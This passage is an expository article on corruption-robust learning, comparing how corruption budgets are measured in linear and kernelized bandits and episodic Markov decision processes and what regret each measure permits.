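# How Corruption Is Measured in Linear Bandits, Kernelized Bandits and Markov Decision Processes

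## Linear, kernelized and Markov decision problems with corrupted feedback

In a bandit problem, a learner picks one action in each of T rounds and sees only the reward for that action. The simplest version has K "arms" (the name comes from slot machines), each with its own unknown average reward. An advertising platform faces this problem when it shows one of K ads on every page view and earns money if the user clicks. It has to show each ad often enough to learn its click rate, but showing a weak ad costs money.

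Most algorithms for this problem assume that feedback is uncorrupted apart from random noise. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, dropped that assumption. One of their examples is click fraud, in which a bot searches repeatedly until a certain ad appears and then does not click, so that the ad's click rate looks low and a competitor's ad replaces it. Even a little corruption can do a lot of damage to active arm elimination, a standard method that plays all arms in turn and permanently discards an arm once its average falls clearly below another's. An adversary who corrupts on the order of log T early rounds can get the best arm discarded. The algorithm never plays that arm again, so it cannot correct the error and earns less than it could have in every remaining round.

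### Regret, deviation and the corruption budget

Regret is the total reward the learner loses compared with always playing the best arm. It equals Σ_t (μ(a*) − μ(a_t)), where μ(a) is the average reward of arm a before any tampering, a* is the best arm and a_t is the arm the learner plays in round t.

The deviation ε_t(a) is the corrupted mean reward of action a in round t minus its true mean reward. If an ad has a true click rate of 0.05 and bots push it down to 0.02 for one page view, the deviation is −0.03. A corruption budget is an upper limit on the total corruption over all rounds, and the learner may or may not know it. Most later work starts from the total in the 2018 paper by Lykouris and colleagues, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the adversary made to any arm's reward. That paper compared realized rewards before and after tampering, but work on linear bandits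 mostly compares means, as ε_t(a) does.

Guarantees in this field typically have the form "regret at most √T + C", up to constants and logarithms, where T is the number of rounds and C is the total corruption. The √T term is roughly what a learner can lose in the worst case with uncorrupted but noisy feedback. With T = 10,000, the bound is 100 without corruption, 120 with C = 20, 200 with C = 100, and 1,100 with C = 1,000, which is still only 0.11 per round. The bound becomes uninformative only when C grows in proportion to T. A bound of the form C√T is much weaker. With C = 100 it already gives 10,000, the most a learner could lose in that many rounds with rewards between 0 and 1. The 2018 bound had this multiplicative form, and *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced it with a sum.

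No algorithm can eliminate the C term. Gupta and colleagues show this with two arms, one that always gives reward 0 and one that always gives reward 1. In each round the adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads. This makes the arms look identical to the learner, which with constant probability picks the worse one in a constant fraction of the rounds. The expected corruption is T/2 and the regret is of the same order. For a smaller C, the adversary does this only in the first 2C rounds.

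The coin-toss example also shows why it matters whether regret counts the corrupted rewards or the true ones. The 2018 paper counted the corrupted rewards, as if the learner really earned them. Gupta and colleagues objected that a platform wants to do well on genuine clicks, not fake ones. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett note in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) that the two versions differ by at most 2C. This difference is harmless when the regret bound already contains C, but counting corrupted rewards can hide a failure. Exp3, an algorithm for rewards that an opponent chooses freely, keeps its regret on corrupted rewards near √T however large C is. In the coin-toss example, it loses heavily in the honest rounds and gains as much in the swapped ones, so it fails on the true rewards, as every other algorithm does.

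### Actions that share information

A shop with a million products cannot try each of them. In a linear bandit every action is a vector a of d numbers, say the features of a song, and its average reward is the inner product a·θ with an unknown vector θ. The learner plays a_t and observes

r_t = a_t·θ + ε_t(a_t) + noise.

With d = 2 and θ = (0.5, 0.2), the song (1, 0) has an average reward of 0.5, (0, 1) has 0.2, and (0.6, 0.8) has 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46. A learner that has played only (1, 0) and (0, 1) can still predict the average reward of (0.6, 0.8). If an adversary makes the average reward of (1, 0) appear to be 0.1, the prediction for (0.6, 0.8) drops from 0.46 to 0.22, even though the adversary has not corrupted any feedback from that song.

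Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, let ε_t be any bounded function of the action. They also study the adversarial linear bandit, in which an opponent may choose a new θ in every round. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why such an opponent does not already cover corruption. A new θ changes the rewards of all actions together in a linear pattern, whereas corruption can single out the action that the learner drew. With corruption, the regret is also still computed from the clean rewards.

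In a linear contextual bandit, the set of available actions changes every round, like the articles on a news site. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, therefore define regret by comparing the learner's action in each round with the best action available in that round. This benchmark follows a fixed rule, "take the available action with the largest a·θ". Corruption is harder to undo when the set changes, because an action may appear only once. With a fixed set, the learner can play one action many times and average the results, so an adversary must corrupt many of those plays to hide the true reward. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits*, build their method on this effect.

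That 2022 paper concerns kernelized bandits, which give up the linear formula. The actions are points x in some domain, the average reward is an unknown function f(x), and a kernel k(x, x′) specifies how similar two points are. In one of the paper's tests, a robot-pushing task, x holds the settings of a push. The learner assumes that f is smooth in the sense of the kernel; formally, the norm of f in the function space that belongs to the kernel is at most some number B. A linear kernel gives back the linear bandit. For other kernels there may be no finite d to count, and the information gain γ_T plays its part. This is the most that T noisy samples can reveal about f:

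γ_T = max ½ ln det(I + M/λ),

where M is the matrix of similarities between the T sampled points, λ is the noise variance in the learner's model, and the maximum runs over all choices of points. For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, γ_T grows only like a power of log T. For the rougher Matérn kernels the standard bound on it grows like a power of T itself.

The smoothness of f makes the problem solvable, but it also spreads the effect of corruption. The learner uses a sample at x to estimate f at nearby points, so a corrupted sample distorts all of those estimates. Bogunovic and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with an adversary who lowers the samples near the highest peak of f by a third of the peak's height, until a total budget of 3.5 runs out. GP-UCB, the standard algorithm, always plays the point with the highest optimistic estimate. In this example,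 it abandons the whole region around the highest peak early and then keeps sampling around a lower peak.

### Episodes, states and transitions

In an episodic Markov decision process (MDP), unlike in the problems so far, the learner's choice affects what it can do next. Each of T episodes has H steps. At each step, the learner in state s chooses an action a, collects a reward and moves to a new state drawn from a transition law p(·|s, a). A policy specifies the action to take in each state at each step, and its value is the expected total reward of an episode. Regret compares the values of the learner's policies with that of the best fixed policy.

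Routing a data packet across a network in H hops can be modeled as a Markov decision process in which the routers are the states, the outgoing links are the actions, and a quick hop earns a reward of up to 1. If an adversary falsifies the reported speed of a link, only the reported reward changes and the packet travels as before. An adversary who controls a router can do more harm. If it diverts 10 percent of the packets to a dead end at the first hop, those packets lose all reward from the remaining hops, which lowers the average reward per episode by up to 0.1·(H − 1).

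This difference affects the regret a learner can achieve. If an opponent can change the rewards at will but the transition law stays fixed, a learner can still keep regret growing more slowly than T. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe robustness to adversarial rewards as almost free. But Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, cite earlier proofs that a learner facing unrestricted transition changes must suffer regret exponential in H. Long episodes therefore require some limit on transition changes, most commonly a corruption budget.

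A tabular MDP has few enough states and actions to list. A linear MDP can have infinitely many states, but each state-action pair has a vector of d features, and the expected reward and next-state probabilities are both linear in that vector. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) covers both kinds. It lets the adversary replace the entire MDP in a corrupted episode and defines C as the number of such episodes.

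The benchmark for regret also varies more in MDPs than in bandits. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues compare the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode's MDP, corrupted or not. This adds at most CH to the regret on the true MDP, and a term of this size is unavoidable in the worst case. Schlisselberg and colleagues use the best fixed policy under the altered transitions. Wei and colleagues measure regret on the true MDP, which corresponds to using true rewards in bandits.

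### Four choices in a measure of corruption

For a handful of arms, the sum of each round's largest change worked well because the details of the measure mattered little. Rewards lay between 0 and 1, so each round added at most 1 to the total. It also made little difference which arm's change was counted. Di and Gu cite an algorithm whose corruption term is of order KC, up to a logarithmic factor, even when the adversary sees the pulled arm before tampering and C counts only the change on that arm. The coin-toss example, in which the adversary does not see the pull, gives a lower bound of C. The choice of arm therefore changes the corruption term by a factor of about K, which with five ads is a constant that the usual notation hides.

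A factor of K gives no useful guarantee when the domain of actions is continuous. The largest change may be at an action the learner never takes or, when there are many states, at a state it never visits. Defining a corruption budget for these problems requires choosing what the adversary may alter, at which action or state to measure the change, how to combine the rounds, and what distance to use between distributions.

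Settings differ in what the adversary can change. In *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, a set of course notes by Binjolkar, Camilleri and colleagues (2021), the adversary can only replace θ with θ + c_t, so changing the reward for one song also changes the rewards for similar songs. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) allows the adversary to replace the context and all the rewards in up to C rounds. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) studies a learner whose actions also consume limited resources. Its simulated attack lowers the observed reward of the best action by 0.20 and raises its apparent use of two resources by 0.10 each, for a total corruption of 0.40. After 1,000 such attacks in 20,000 rounds, relative regret was 2.008% for a method without protection, 1.383% for one that protected only the rewards and 1.333% for one that protected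 both rewards and resource use. At least for this attack, protecting the rewards provided nearly all of the benefit.

The deviation can be measured at the action the learner played or at the action where it is largest. In an MDP, the maximum is taken over states as well as actions. At every step of every episode, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) takes the largest change in loss over all state-action pairs, including those the learner never reaches.

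Summing the deviations across rounds gives the same total for 100 rounds with a deviation of 1 as for 10,000 rounds with a deviation of 0.01. Squaring the deviations before summing, or counting the affected rounds, distinguishes these cases. A sum also works badly when deviations have no upper limit, because a single extreme reading can exceed any budget. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch, 2025) is motivated by laboratory work, where a contaminated dish or a broken sensor can produce such a reading. It limits the number of corrupted samples but not the size of the corruption.

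When only mean rewards change, the distance is the difference between the means. A transition law is a probability distribution over next states, and two such distributions can be compared by differences of probabilities, by their ratios, or by the change in reward plus expected future value. Wei and colleagues use the last of these, taking the worst case over all bounded value functions. Their measure is never smaller than the largest change in any policy's value, but it can be much larger. For example, if an adversary diverts every packet from one router to another that is just as fast, the next-state probabilities change almost as much as possible, but no policy earns any less.

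## Counting the largest deviation over all actions or only the one on the action played

Suppose arm A has an average reward of 0.25 and arm B an average reward of 0.375. In each of 10,000 rounds, an adversary plans to lower the reward of B by 0.25, which would make B look worse than A, with an average of 0.125. A learner who plays B in 100 of those rounds and A in the others sees only 100 of the planned changes. The total corruption is 2,500 if every planned change counts, and 25 if only the changes on the played arm count.

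These totals are the two most common measures of corruption:

C∞ = Σ_t max_a |ε_t(a)|,

C = Σ_t |ε_t(a_t)|.

In each round, C∞ counts the largest deviation over all actions, while C counts only the deviation on a_t, the action the learner played. C is therefore never larger than C∞.

Liu and colleagues call C∞ the weak measure and C the strong measure, which is confusing because C is the smaller number. The names come from the adversaries: a strong adversary sees the learner's action before choosing the corruption, and a weak adversary has to choose first. "Strong" also fits the guarantee, because regret of at most √T + C implies regret of at most √T + C∞, but the reverse does not hold. In the example, the learner loses 0.125 in each of the 9,900 rounds in which it plays A, about 1,238 in total. This is within the bound √T + C∞, which is 2,600, but about ten times the bound √T + C, which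 is 125.

Terminology varies between papers, as does the meaning of C. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, call C the total "attack" and C∞ the total "corruption". They call an adversary who moves before the learner "medium" and one who ignores the learner's behavior altogether "weak". He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, use C for the deviations on played actions, but *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses it for the sum of the largest deviations. Two bounds of the form √T + C may therefore give very different guarantees.

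### Seeing the action or planning for every action

Liu and colleagues prove that two apparent differences between earlier papers, when the adversary moves and which sum limits the adversary, are the same difference.

An adversary who sees the action follows a rule ε(H, a) in round t, where H is the history through round t − 1 and a is the action the learner has just played. In the example, the adversary subtracts 0.25 if the learner played B and does nothing if it played A. Before round t begins, H is fixed and only a is unknown, so the adversary can list its response to every possible action in advance in a table, ε_t(a) = ε(H, a). Here the table has two entries, 0 for A and −0.25 for B.

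Suppose the adversary instead commits to this table before the learner moves. When the learner plays a_t, it receives the reward plus the table's entry for a_t, which is what it would have received from the adversary who waits to see the action. The learner therefore makes the same choices and has the same regret. The adversary who waits changes only one reward per round, by |ε(H, a_t)|. To give the adversary who commits the same total, C, we must count only the size of the table entry for a_t in each round. Conversely, an adversary who sees the action can make the same change as one who commits by looking up that action's entry in the table.

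The same argument works for C∞. In each round, a weak adversary fixes a level of corruption before the learner moves and must stay within it whichever action the learner plays. This is equivalent to choosing a table of corruptions, one for each action, in which no entry exceeds the level. The lowest such level is the table's largest entry, and summing these largest entries over the rounds gives C∞.

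A theorist can therefore assume the same adversary in both cases, one who knows the history but not the current action, and change only the sum. Liu and colleagues do this throughout their paper. In Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, the adversary sees both the action and the random noise. If the noise is symmetric, the adversary could add 0.1 to the reward whenever the noise is positive and subtract 0.1 whenever it is negative. The mean reward would not change, so a sum of mean deviations would be zero even though the adversary altered every observation. Bogunovic and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the changes to the observed rewards.

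### The learner's own play changes C

For a fixed plan, C∞ does not depend on what the learner does, but C does. Consider a second learner that faces the plan from the example and alternates between the two arms. It plays B 5,000 times, so C is 1,250, and it loses 0.125 in each of the other 5,000 rounds, for a regret of 625. Under the same plan, the first learner had one fiftieth of the corruption (C = 25) but about twice the regret (1,238). Its C was small because it largely stopped playing B, the best arm. Comparing the regret of two algorithms at the same C therefore does not ensure that they faced the same environment.

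A budget makes the comparison fairer, because it limits the adversary's total corruption against any learner. Under this measure, the budget lasts longer when the learner plays the corrupted action less often. A budget of 25 is enough to corrupt 100 plays of B. Against the alternating learner, it lasts 200 rounds, after which the learner sees the true rewards of B. If the learner instead plays B once every 100 rounds, the budget lasts for all 10,000 rounds.

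Many algorithms choose actions at random, and the gap between the measures then depends on the probabilities. If the learner plays action a with probability p_t(a), the expected contribution of round t to C is Σ_a p_t(a)·|ε_t(a)|. If an adversary corrupts only one action, and the learner plays that action with probability 0.01, the expected value of C is therefore about C∞/100.

Di and Gu explain why this matters for algorithms with importance weighting, which divide each observed reward by the probability of the action so that rarely played actions are not underestimated. If the probability is 0.01, a corruption of 1 on that action shifts the reward estimate by 100. An adversary limited by C can save its budget for the rounds in which the learner draws this action. An adversary limited by C∞ must plan a corruption of 1 in about 100 rounds before the learner draws the action once, so it uses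 about 100 of its budget to cause the same shift.

Wang and colleagues make a similar comparison for K arms. An adversary who sees the pull can ruin a learner by pushing the best arm's reward below the second best's whenever the learner pulls the best arm. If the learner soon stops pulling it, the total corruption is of order log T, or T raised to some power below 1, depending on the algorithm. An adversary who cannot see the pull has to corrupt the best arm in all T rounds. Wang and colleagues also note that the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues relies on random pulls for protection, so it does not work against an adversary who sees the pull.

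The difference disappears when the learner is deterministic. Its next action follows from the history, so an adversary who knows the algorithm can predict that action and set the deviation of every other action to zero, which makes C∞ equal to C. Liu and colleagues use this to show that deterministic algorithms cannot benefit from the weaker dependence on the dimension d that C∞ otherwise allows.

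### When the learner does not know C∞

A learner who knows the budget can make allowance for it. In the elimination algorithm that Wang and colleagues analyze, the margin of error for an arm after N pulls is

√(log(2/δ)/N) + C/N,

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. The first term covers noise. The second covers the worst case, in which the adversary spent its whole budget on these N pulls. With C = 25 and N = 100 it equals 0.25, which is enough to keep arm B in play even though B appears to be 0.125 worse than A. With an allowance that is too small, the learner may discard the best arm. If the allowance is too large, the learner keeps bad arms for longer, and its regret grows with the allowance instead of with the actual corruption.

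Wei and colleagues solve this problem for C∞ with a method called model selection. They run several copies of an algorithm that needs to know the budget, each with a different guess. The lowest guess is around √T, because the regret bound already contains a √T term, so smaller guesses would not improve it. With T = 10,000, eight copies could use the guesses 128, 256, 512 and so on up to 16,384.

In every round the learner draws one copy at random and lets it choose the action. It draws the copy with guess 128 a little more than half of the time, the copy with guess 256 a quarter of the time, the next an eighth of the time, and so on. The adversary has to fix its deviations before the draw, so a copy that acts in an eighth of the rounds meets only about an eighth of the total corruption, or about 64 if the total is 512. The copy with guess 256 acts in a quarter of the rounds, so it also has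 to allow for about 64, plus a small margin for chance, and the same holds for all the others. As a result, the learner loses about as much reward through the copies with large guesses as through those with small ones.

The learner must also detect when a guess is too low. It divides each copy's total reward by the copy's probability to make the totals comparable. If a copy with a smaller guess falls behind one with a larger guess by more than noise and the allowances can account for, the learner removes the lowest guess and restarts with the others. Wei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this happens only after the corruption has exceeded the lowest guess. With C∞ = 400, the learner may remove 128 and 256 but will keep 512. A guess that is too low but never causes a copy to fall behind does little harm, because there is always a copy with a sufficient guess to compare against.

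The guess doubles at each restart, so the total regret over all stages is little more than the regret of the last one. According to Liu and colleagues, not knowing C∞ in linear bandits multiplies the whole bound by a factor of log T. The method also works when the set of actions changes in every round. For this case, *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* cites a bound from Wei and colleagues that is linear in an unknown C∞ but has high powers of d. It also cites a bound with lower powers of d for action sets drawn independently from one distribution, and extends that bound to sets that follow a Markov chain.

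Some extra regret is unavoidable even against a very limited adversary. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who has to learn what price to charge. If the seller does not know the budget, no algorithm can guarantee regret of order C + log T with probability at least 1 − 1/T, even if the adversary fixes all its attacks in advance. At this level of confidence, the regret must include a term of order log² T. The regret bound of Gupta and colleagues' algorithm for K arms has a term of the same order. The extra logarithm is small compared with √T.

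### When the learner does not know C

The method of Wei and colleagues requires that a copy acting in an eighth of the rounds receives an eighth of the corruption. This fails for C, which counts only the deviation on the action played. The adversary can plan deviations on actions that mostly one copy chooses, and that copy may then receive all of C.

Bogunovic and colleagues prove that no other method can succeed either. Their proof compares two noiseless situations that the learner cannot tell apart. They change the arm vectors between the two, but fixed arms (½, 0) and (0, ½), which are arms A and B from the example, give the same rewards.

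In the first situation, θ = (½, ¼) and there is no adversary, so A gives a reward of 0.25 and B gives 0.125. Suppose the algorithm guarantees regret of at most R without corruption. Each play of B adds 0.125 to the regret, so the algorithm plays B at most 8R times.

In the second situation θ = (½, ¾), so A still gives a reward of 0.25, but B gives 0.375 and is the better arm. Whenever the learner plays B, the adversary lowers the reward by 0.25, to 0.125. The learner now sees exactly the rewards of the first situation, so it again plays B at most 8R times. The adversary therefore needs a budget of at most 8R × 0.25 = 2R. The learner plays A in the remaining rounds, of which there are at least T − 8R, and loses 0.125 in each.

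With T = 1,000,000 and R = √T = 1,000, the learner plays B at most 8,000 times, the adversary uses at most 2,000 of corruption, and the regret is at least 124,000. A bound of √T + C would be 3,000. The gap widens as T grows, because the regret is proportional to T and the corruption budget only to √T, so constant and logarithmic factors in the bound cannot close it.

This argument does not apply to a learner that knows C may be 2,000. A guarantee of √T + C allows it regret of 3,000 in the first situation, rather than about 1,000, and it can use the difference to keep testing B. The impossibility applies to a single algorithm that must have regret near √T when there is no corruption and regret linear in C for every other C.

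If the learner randomizes, the same example is consistent with a regret bound linear in C∞. An adversary who cannot predict when the learner will try B has to plan a deviation of 0.25 in almost every round, so C∞ is about 250,000 and a regret of 124,000 lies within the bound. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can predict the 8,000 plays of B and deviate only in those rounds, so C∞ falls to 2,000 as well. An algorithm whose regret is near √T without corruption and linear in an unknown C∞ must therefore randomize, as the algorithm of Wei and colleagues does when it draws a copy.

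### Guessing the budget

A learner who does not know C can run an algorithm for known budgets with √T as the budget. These algorithms need only an upper limit on C, so if C is at most √T, the regret is at most of order √T. If C is larger than √T, this guarantee no longer applies, but the regret is still at most T because rewards lie between 0 and 1, and T is then smaller than C². In both cases the regret is at most of order √T + C², which is the bound that Liu and colleagues give for an unknown C.

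This formula overstates the regret when C is small. With T = 1,000,000 and C = 500, √T + C² is 251,000, but the regret is at most about 2,000 because the guess was correct. More precisely, He et al. show that when C is unknown, their algorithm has regret of order d√T, up to logarithms, as long as C is at most √T. When C is above √T, any algorithm that is nearly optimal without corruption can have regret of order T.

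Bogunovic and colleagues reach C² differently. Their algorithm proceeds in phases that double in length, and its allowance for corruption generally shrinks from phase to phase. In late phases the allowance may be smaller than C, and the adversary can then make the algorithm eliminate the best arm. But by then each phase contains many plays, say m, so the adversary can only make the learner prefer an arm that is worse by about C/m. At most about C·m rounds remain, so the additional loss is about C². Their bound left open what is possible for C between T^(1/4) and √T, where C² is larger than √T. He and colleagues show that regret of order √T is possible there too, apart from d and logarithms.

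A larger guess protects against more corruption but increases the regret bound when there is none. The table shows this for T = 1,000,000, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and dimension factors.

| Actual C | Learner knows C | Guess of 1,000 (√T) | Guess of 31,623 (T^(3/4)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 32,623 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 32,623 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 1,000,000 | 32,623 |
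| 100,000 | 101,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A guess of T^α gives regret of order T^α + C^(1/α) for any ½ ≤ α < 1. Wang and colleagues prove that this trade-off cannot be improved, because any algorithm with a bound of the form T^α + C^β must have β ≥ 1/α. They also use model selection over several guesses in this setting, which gives expected regret of order C√T or √C·T^(2/3) for a fixed number of arms. When C is at least 1, the first bound is no better as a worst-case guarantee than the bound from a single fixed guess of √T, and the second is no better than the bound from a single fixed guess of T^(2/3).

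Most papers that use C therefore assume that the learner knows it. Di and Gu make this assumption, as do Kim, Lee and Yun (2026) in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, which covers rewards such as clicks, whose probability is not linear in the features. An advertising platform is unlikely to know how many fake clicks it will receive. It may be able to give an upper limit, which is sufficient, but its guarantee then depends on that limit even if there are no fake clicks.

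There is an exception when the learner never neglects any direction for long. Bogunovic and colleagues study a contextual problem in which the feature vectors of all the arms vary randomly in every round. This variation means that even a greedy learner, who always picks the arm that looks best, keeps collecting information about every component of θ, so an adversary cannot hide a good arm by corrupting a few rare plays. The greedy learner's regret is of order (√(dT) + C log T)/λ, up to logarithms in the first term, and the learner does not need to know C. Here λ measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least, so the bound becomes useless when there is hardly any variation.

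Their simulations agree with this. In one, with 25 arms, 5,000 rounds and a budget of 50, an adversary reversed the sign of the mean rewards. Without random variation in the features, regret was still growing linearly at the end, whereas with enough variation it had almost stopped growing. In a test on film ratings, the learner chose among 30 randomly selected films in each of 20,000 rounds, and the adversary had a budget of 150. The greedy method and two standard algorithms all recovered, even without any variation added to the films' features. Bogunovic and colleagues caution that a stronger attack than the ones they tried might still cause linear regret.

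## What each measure costs in a linear bandit with fixed actions

Even when the learner knows the budget, an adversary can cause more regret than its total corruption. Suppose a platform shows ten ads at random during 1,000 page views, so that each ad gets about 100 views. An adversary with a budget of 50 wants to make the best ad look bad. If it sees which ad appears, it can use the whole budget on the best ad's views and lower that ad's average by 0.5. If it has to plan before each draw, the platform shows a different ad about nine times in ten, so only about 5 of the 50 takes effect and the average falls by 0.05.

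With K arms and m rounds, each arm gets about m/K plays. An adversary who sees the draws can shift one arm's average by C/(m/K) = KC/m, while one who plans in advance can shift it by only about C∞/m. If the shift makes the learner prefer a wrong arm for another m rounds, the loss can reach KC against the first adversary and C∞ against the second.

These are also the best possible rates for K arms, up to constants and logarithms. Liu and colleagues point out that regret of √(KT) + C∞ requires no special protection. Exp3.P, a version of Exp3 whose guarantee holds with high probability, achieves it without knowing C∞. Its regret on the corrupted rewards is about √(KT). To get the regret on the true rewards, we have to add at most

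Σ_t |ε_t(a*)| + Σ_t |ε_t(a_t)|,

where a* is the best arm. Each sum is at most C∞. The sum over played arms is C, but the sum for a* also includes rounds in which the learner played something else, so C does not limit it. An adversary can plan to corrupt a* in every round and still have a small C if the learner rarely plays a*.

BARBAR (Gupta et al., 2019) improves on Exp3.P when the best arm is clearly ahead of the others, because its regret without corruption then grows like log² T instead of √T. But its corruption term is of order KC∞, while the lower bound is only of order C∞. With K = 100 ads and C∞ = 1,000, KC∞ is 100,000. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, remove the factor K with BARBAT, a modified version of BARBAR that matches the lower bound up to a logarithm. No algorithm can remove this factor when corruption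 is measured by C. Hu and Chen also extend BARBAT to several learners working together and to feedback that arrives in batches.

### How one observation affects every estimate

In a linear bandit, the number of actions can be far larger than the dimension d, so a cost of K per unit of corruption would be useless. Liu and colleagues prove that d takes over the role of K for the strong measure, and that the weak measure costs only √d. Their algorithm, randomized phased elimination, has regret of order

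d√T + min(dC, √d·C∞),

up to logarithms, and neither corruption term can be improved. Both terms come from the same estimator, which the learner uses to predict the rewards of all actions from plays of a few.

The learner chooses these few with a G-optimal design, a probability distribution p over the actions that minimizes the uncertainty about the most uncertain action. Let G = Σ_a p(a) a aᵀ. If the learner draws actions from p, the variance of its reward estimate for an action b is proportional to bᵀG⁻¹b. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some distribution keeps bᵀG⁻¹b at or below d for every action b, and that no distribution does better when the actions span all d dimensions.

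Suppose the three songs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Under the design, the learner plays each of the first two songs half of the time and never plays the third. Then G is half the identity matrix, and bᵀG⁻¹b equals 2 for all three songs, so the learner knows as much about the third song as about the other two.

After m rounds, the learner computes the estimate θ̂ = (mG)⁻¹ Σ_t a_t r_t. Its prediction for action b is a weighted average of the observed rewards:

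b·θ̂ = (1/m) Σ_t w(b, a_t) r_t, with w(b, a) = bᵀG⁻¹a.

For the song (0.6, 0.8), a play of (1, 0) has weight 1.2 and a play of (0, 1) has weight 1.6. If the average rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 0.5 and 0.2, the prediction is ½(1.2 × 0.5 + 1.6 × 0.2) = 0.46, the correct value. The weights also scale the error from corruption, because a deviation ε_t(a_t) changes the prediction for b by w(b, a_t)·ε_t(a_t)/m.

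### Two bounds on the same error

If the adversary sees the action, we have to assume that it corrupts the plays with the largest weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|w(b, a)| ≤ √(bᵀG⁻¹b) · √(aᵀG⁻¹a) ≤ √d · √d = d.

Each unit of corruption on a played action therefore changes the prediction by at most d/m, and the total error is at most dC/m.

If the adversary fixes its deviations before the draw, what matters is the average weight, not the largest. The average of w(b, a)² under p is

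bᵀG⁻¹ (Σ_a p(a) a aᵀ) G⁻¹b = bᵀG⁻¹b ≤ d,

because the sum in the middle is G itself. The average of |w(b, a)| is therefore at most √d. In round t, the expected change in the prediction is at most √d·max_a |ε_t(a)|/m, and adding up the rounds gives √d·C∞/m. The actual error varies around this expectation because the draws are random, but the variation is no larger than the error from ordinary noise.

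Suppose d = 100 and the design plays 100 orthogonal unit vectors equally often. To predict the reward of one vector, the learner uses only the plays of that vector, which make up 1 percent of the rounds. Each has weight d = 100, so the largest weight is 100 and the average over all rounds is 1. For the mixed action (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1), every play has weight 10, so the largest and the average weight are both √d. An adversary who sees the draws does the most damage by attacking a single vector, while one who doesn't see them can do more by shifting all 100 rewards in the same direction, which distorts the prediction for the mixed action. This is why the factor multiplying C∞ is only 1 with K separate arms but up to √d in a linear bandit.

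In a phase of 100,000 rounds with d = 100, a budget of 1,000 allows an error of up to 1 if it limits C, and up to 0.1 if it limits C∞. For a given attack, however, either bound can be the smaller one. If the adversary plans to corrupt only one of the 100 vectors, C is about C∞/100, so dC is about C∞ and √d·C∞ is ten times as large. If it corrupts all actions equally, C equals C∞, and the bound with C∞ is a tenth of the bound with C. The two bounds are equal when C = C∞/√d.

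The factor √d also depends on the adversary's freedom to choose any function ε_t. In the model that Binjolkar and colleagues use, corruption replaces θ with θ + c_t, so the deviation at action a is a·c_t. The expected change in the prediction for b is then

(1/m) bᵀG⁻¹ (Σ_a p(a) a aᵀ) c_t = b·c_t/m,

which is exactly the deviation at b, without any magnification. For this kind of corruption, they present an algorithm with regret of order d√T + C∞, up to logarithms. An adversary has to break the linear pattern to make a unit of corruption cost more.

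### From estimation error to regret

Randomized phased elimination starts with all actions and runs in phases that double in length. In each phase, it computes a G-optimal design for the remaining actions, draws an action from this design in every round, and estimates θ from that phase alone. It then discards every action whose predicted reward is below the highest prediction by more than the sum of two allowances, one of order √(d/m) for noise and one of 2Z/m for corruption. Here Z is √d·C∞ if the learner is given C∞, and dC if it is given C. The factor of 2 is necessary because corruption can raise one prediction and lower the other.

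With this allowance, the best action remains after every phase with high probability. Any other remaining action is worse than the best by at most a constant times (√(d/m) + Z/m). The next phase lasts 2m rounds, so playing these actions adds at most on the order of √(dm) + Z to the regret. Over the roughly log T phases, the noise terms sum to at most a constant times the noise term of the longest phase, and the corruption terms sum to the order of Z log T.

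The noise term also depends on the logarithm of the number of actions, because the predictions must be accurate for all actions at once. With K actions, the noise term is of order √(dT log K), up to a further logarithmic factor. If there are infinitely many actions, the learner can use only a grid of about T^d of them. Since log(T^d) = d log T, the noise term then becomes d√T, again up to logarithmic factors.

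An earlier elimination method by Bogunovic and colleagues had a corruption term of order d^(3/2)·C. It plays every action in its design a minimum number of times, on the order of m/d, and averages the rewards of each action before estimating θ. An adversary with budget C can shift one of these averages by about dC/m, but this uses its whole budget. The proof nevertheless allows for a shift of this size in all averages at once, which adds a factor of √d when the learner predicts the rewards of other actions from them. In 2022, He and colleagues reduced the term to dC with a different method, which also works when the available actions change. The bound √d·C∞ was new in 2024. Before then, the best upper bound in terms of C∞ was d√T + dC∞, whose corruption term was √d times the lower bound's.

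### Hiding the best of d orthogonal arms

Bogunovic and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order dC, even if it knows C. Their construction has no noise, and its d arms are orthogonal unit vectors. One arm gives reward 1 and the others give 0. The adversary lowers the good arm's reward to 0 the first C times the learner plays it, and each change uses 1 unit of its budget C.

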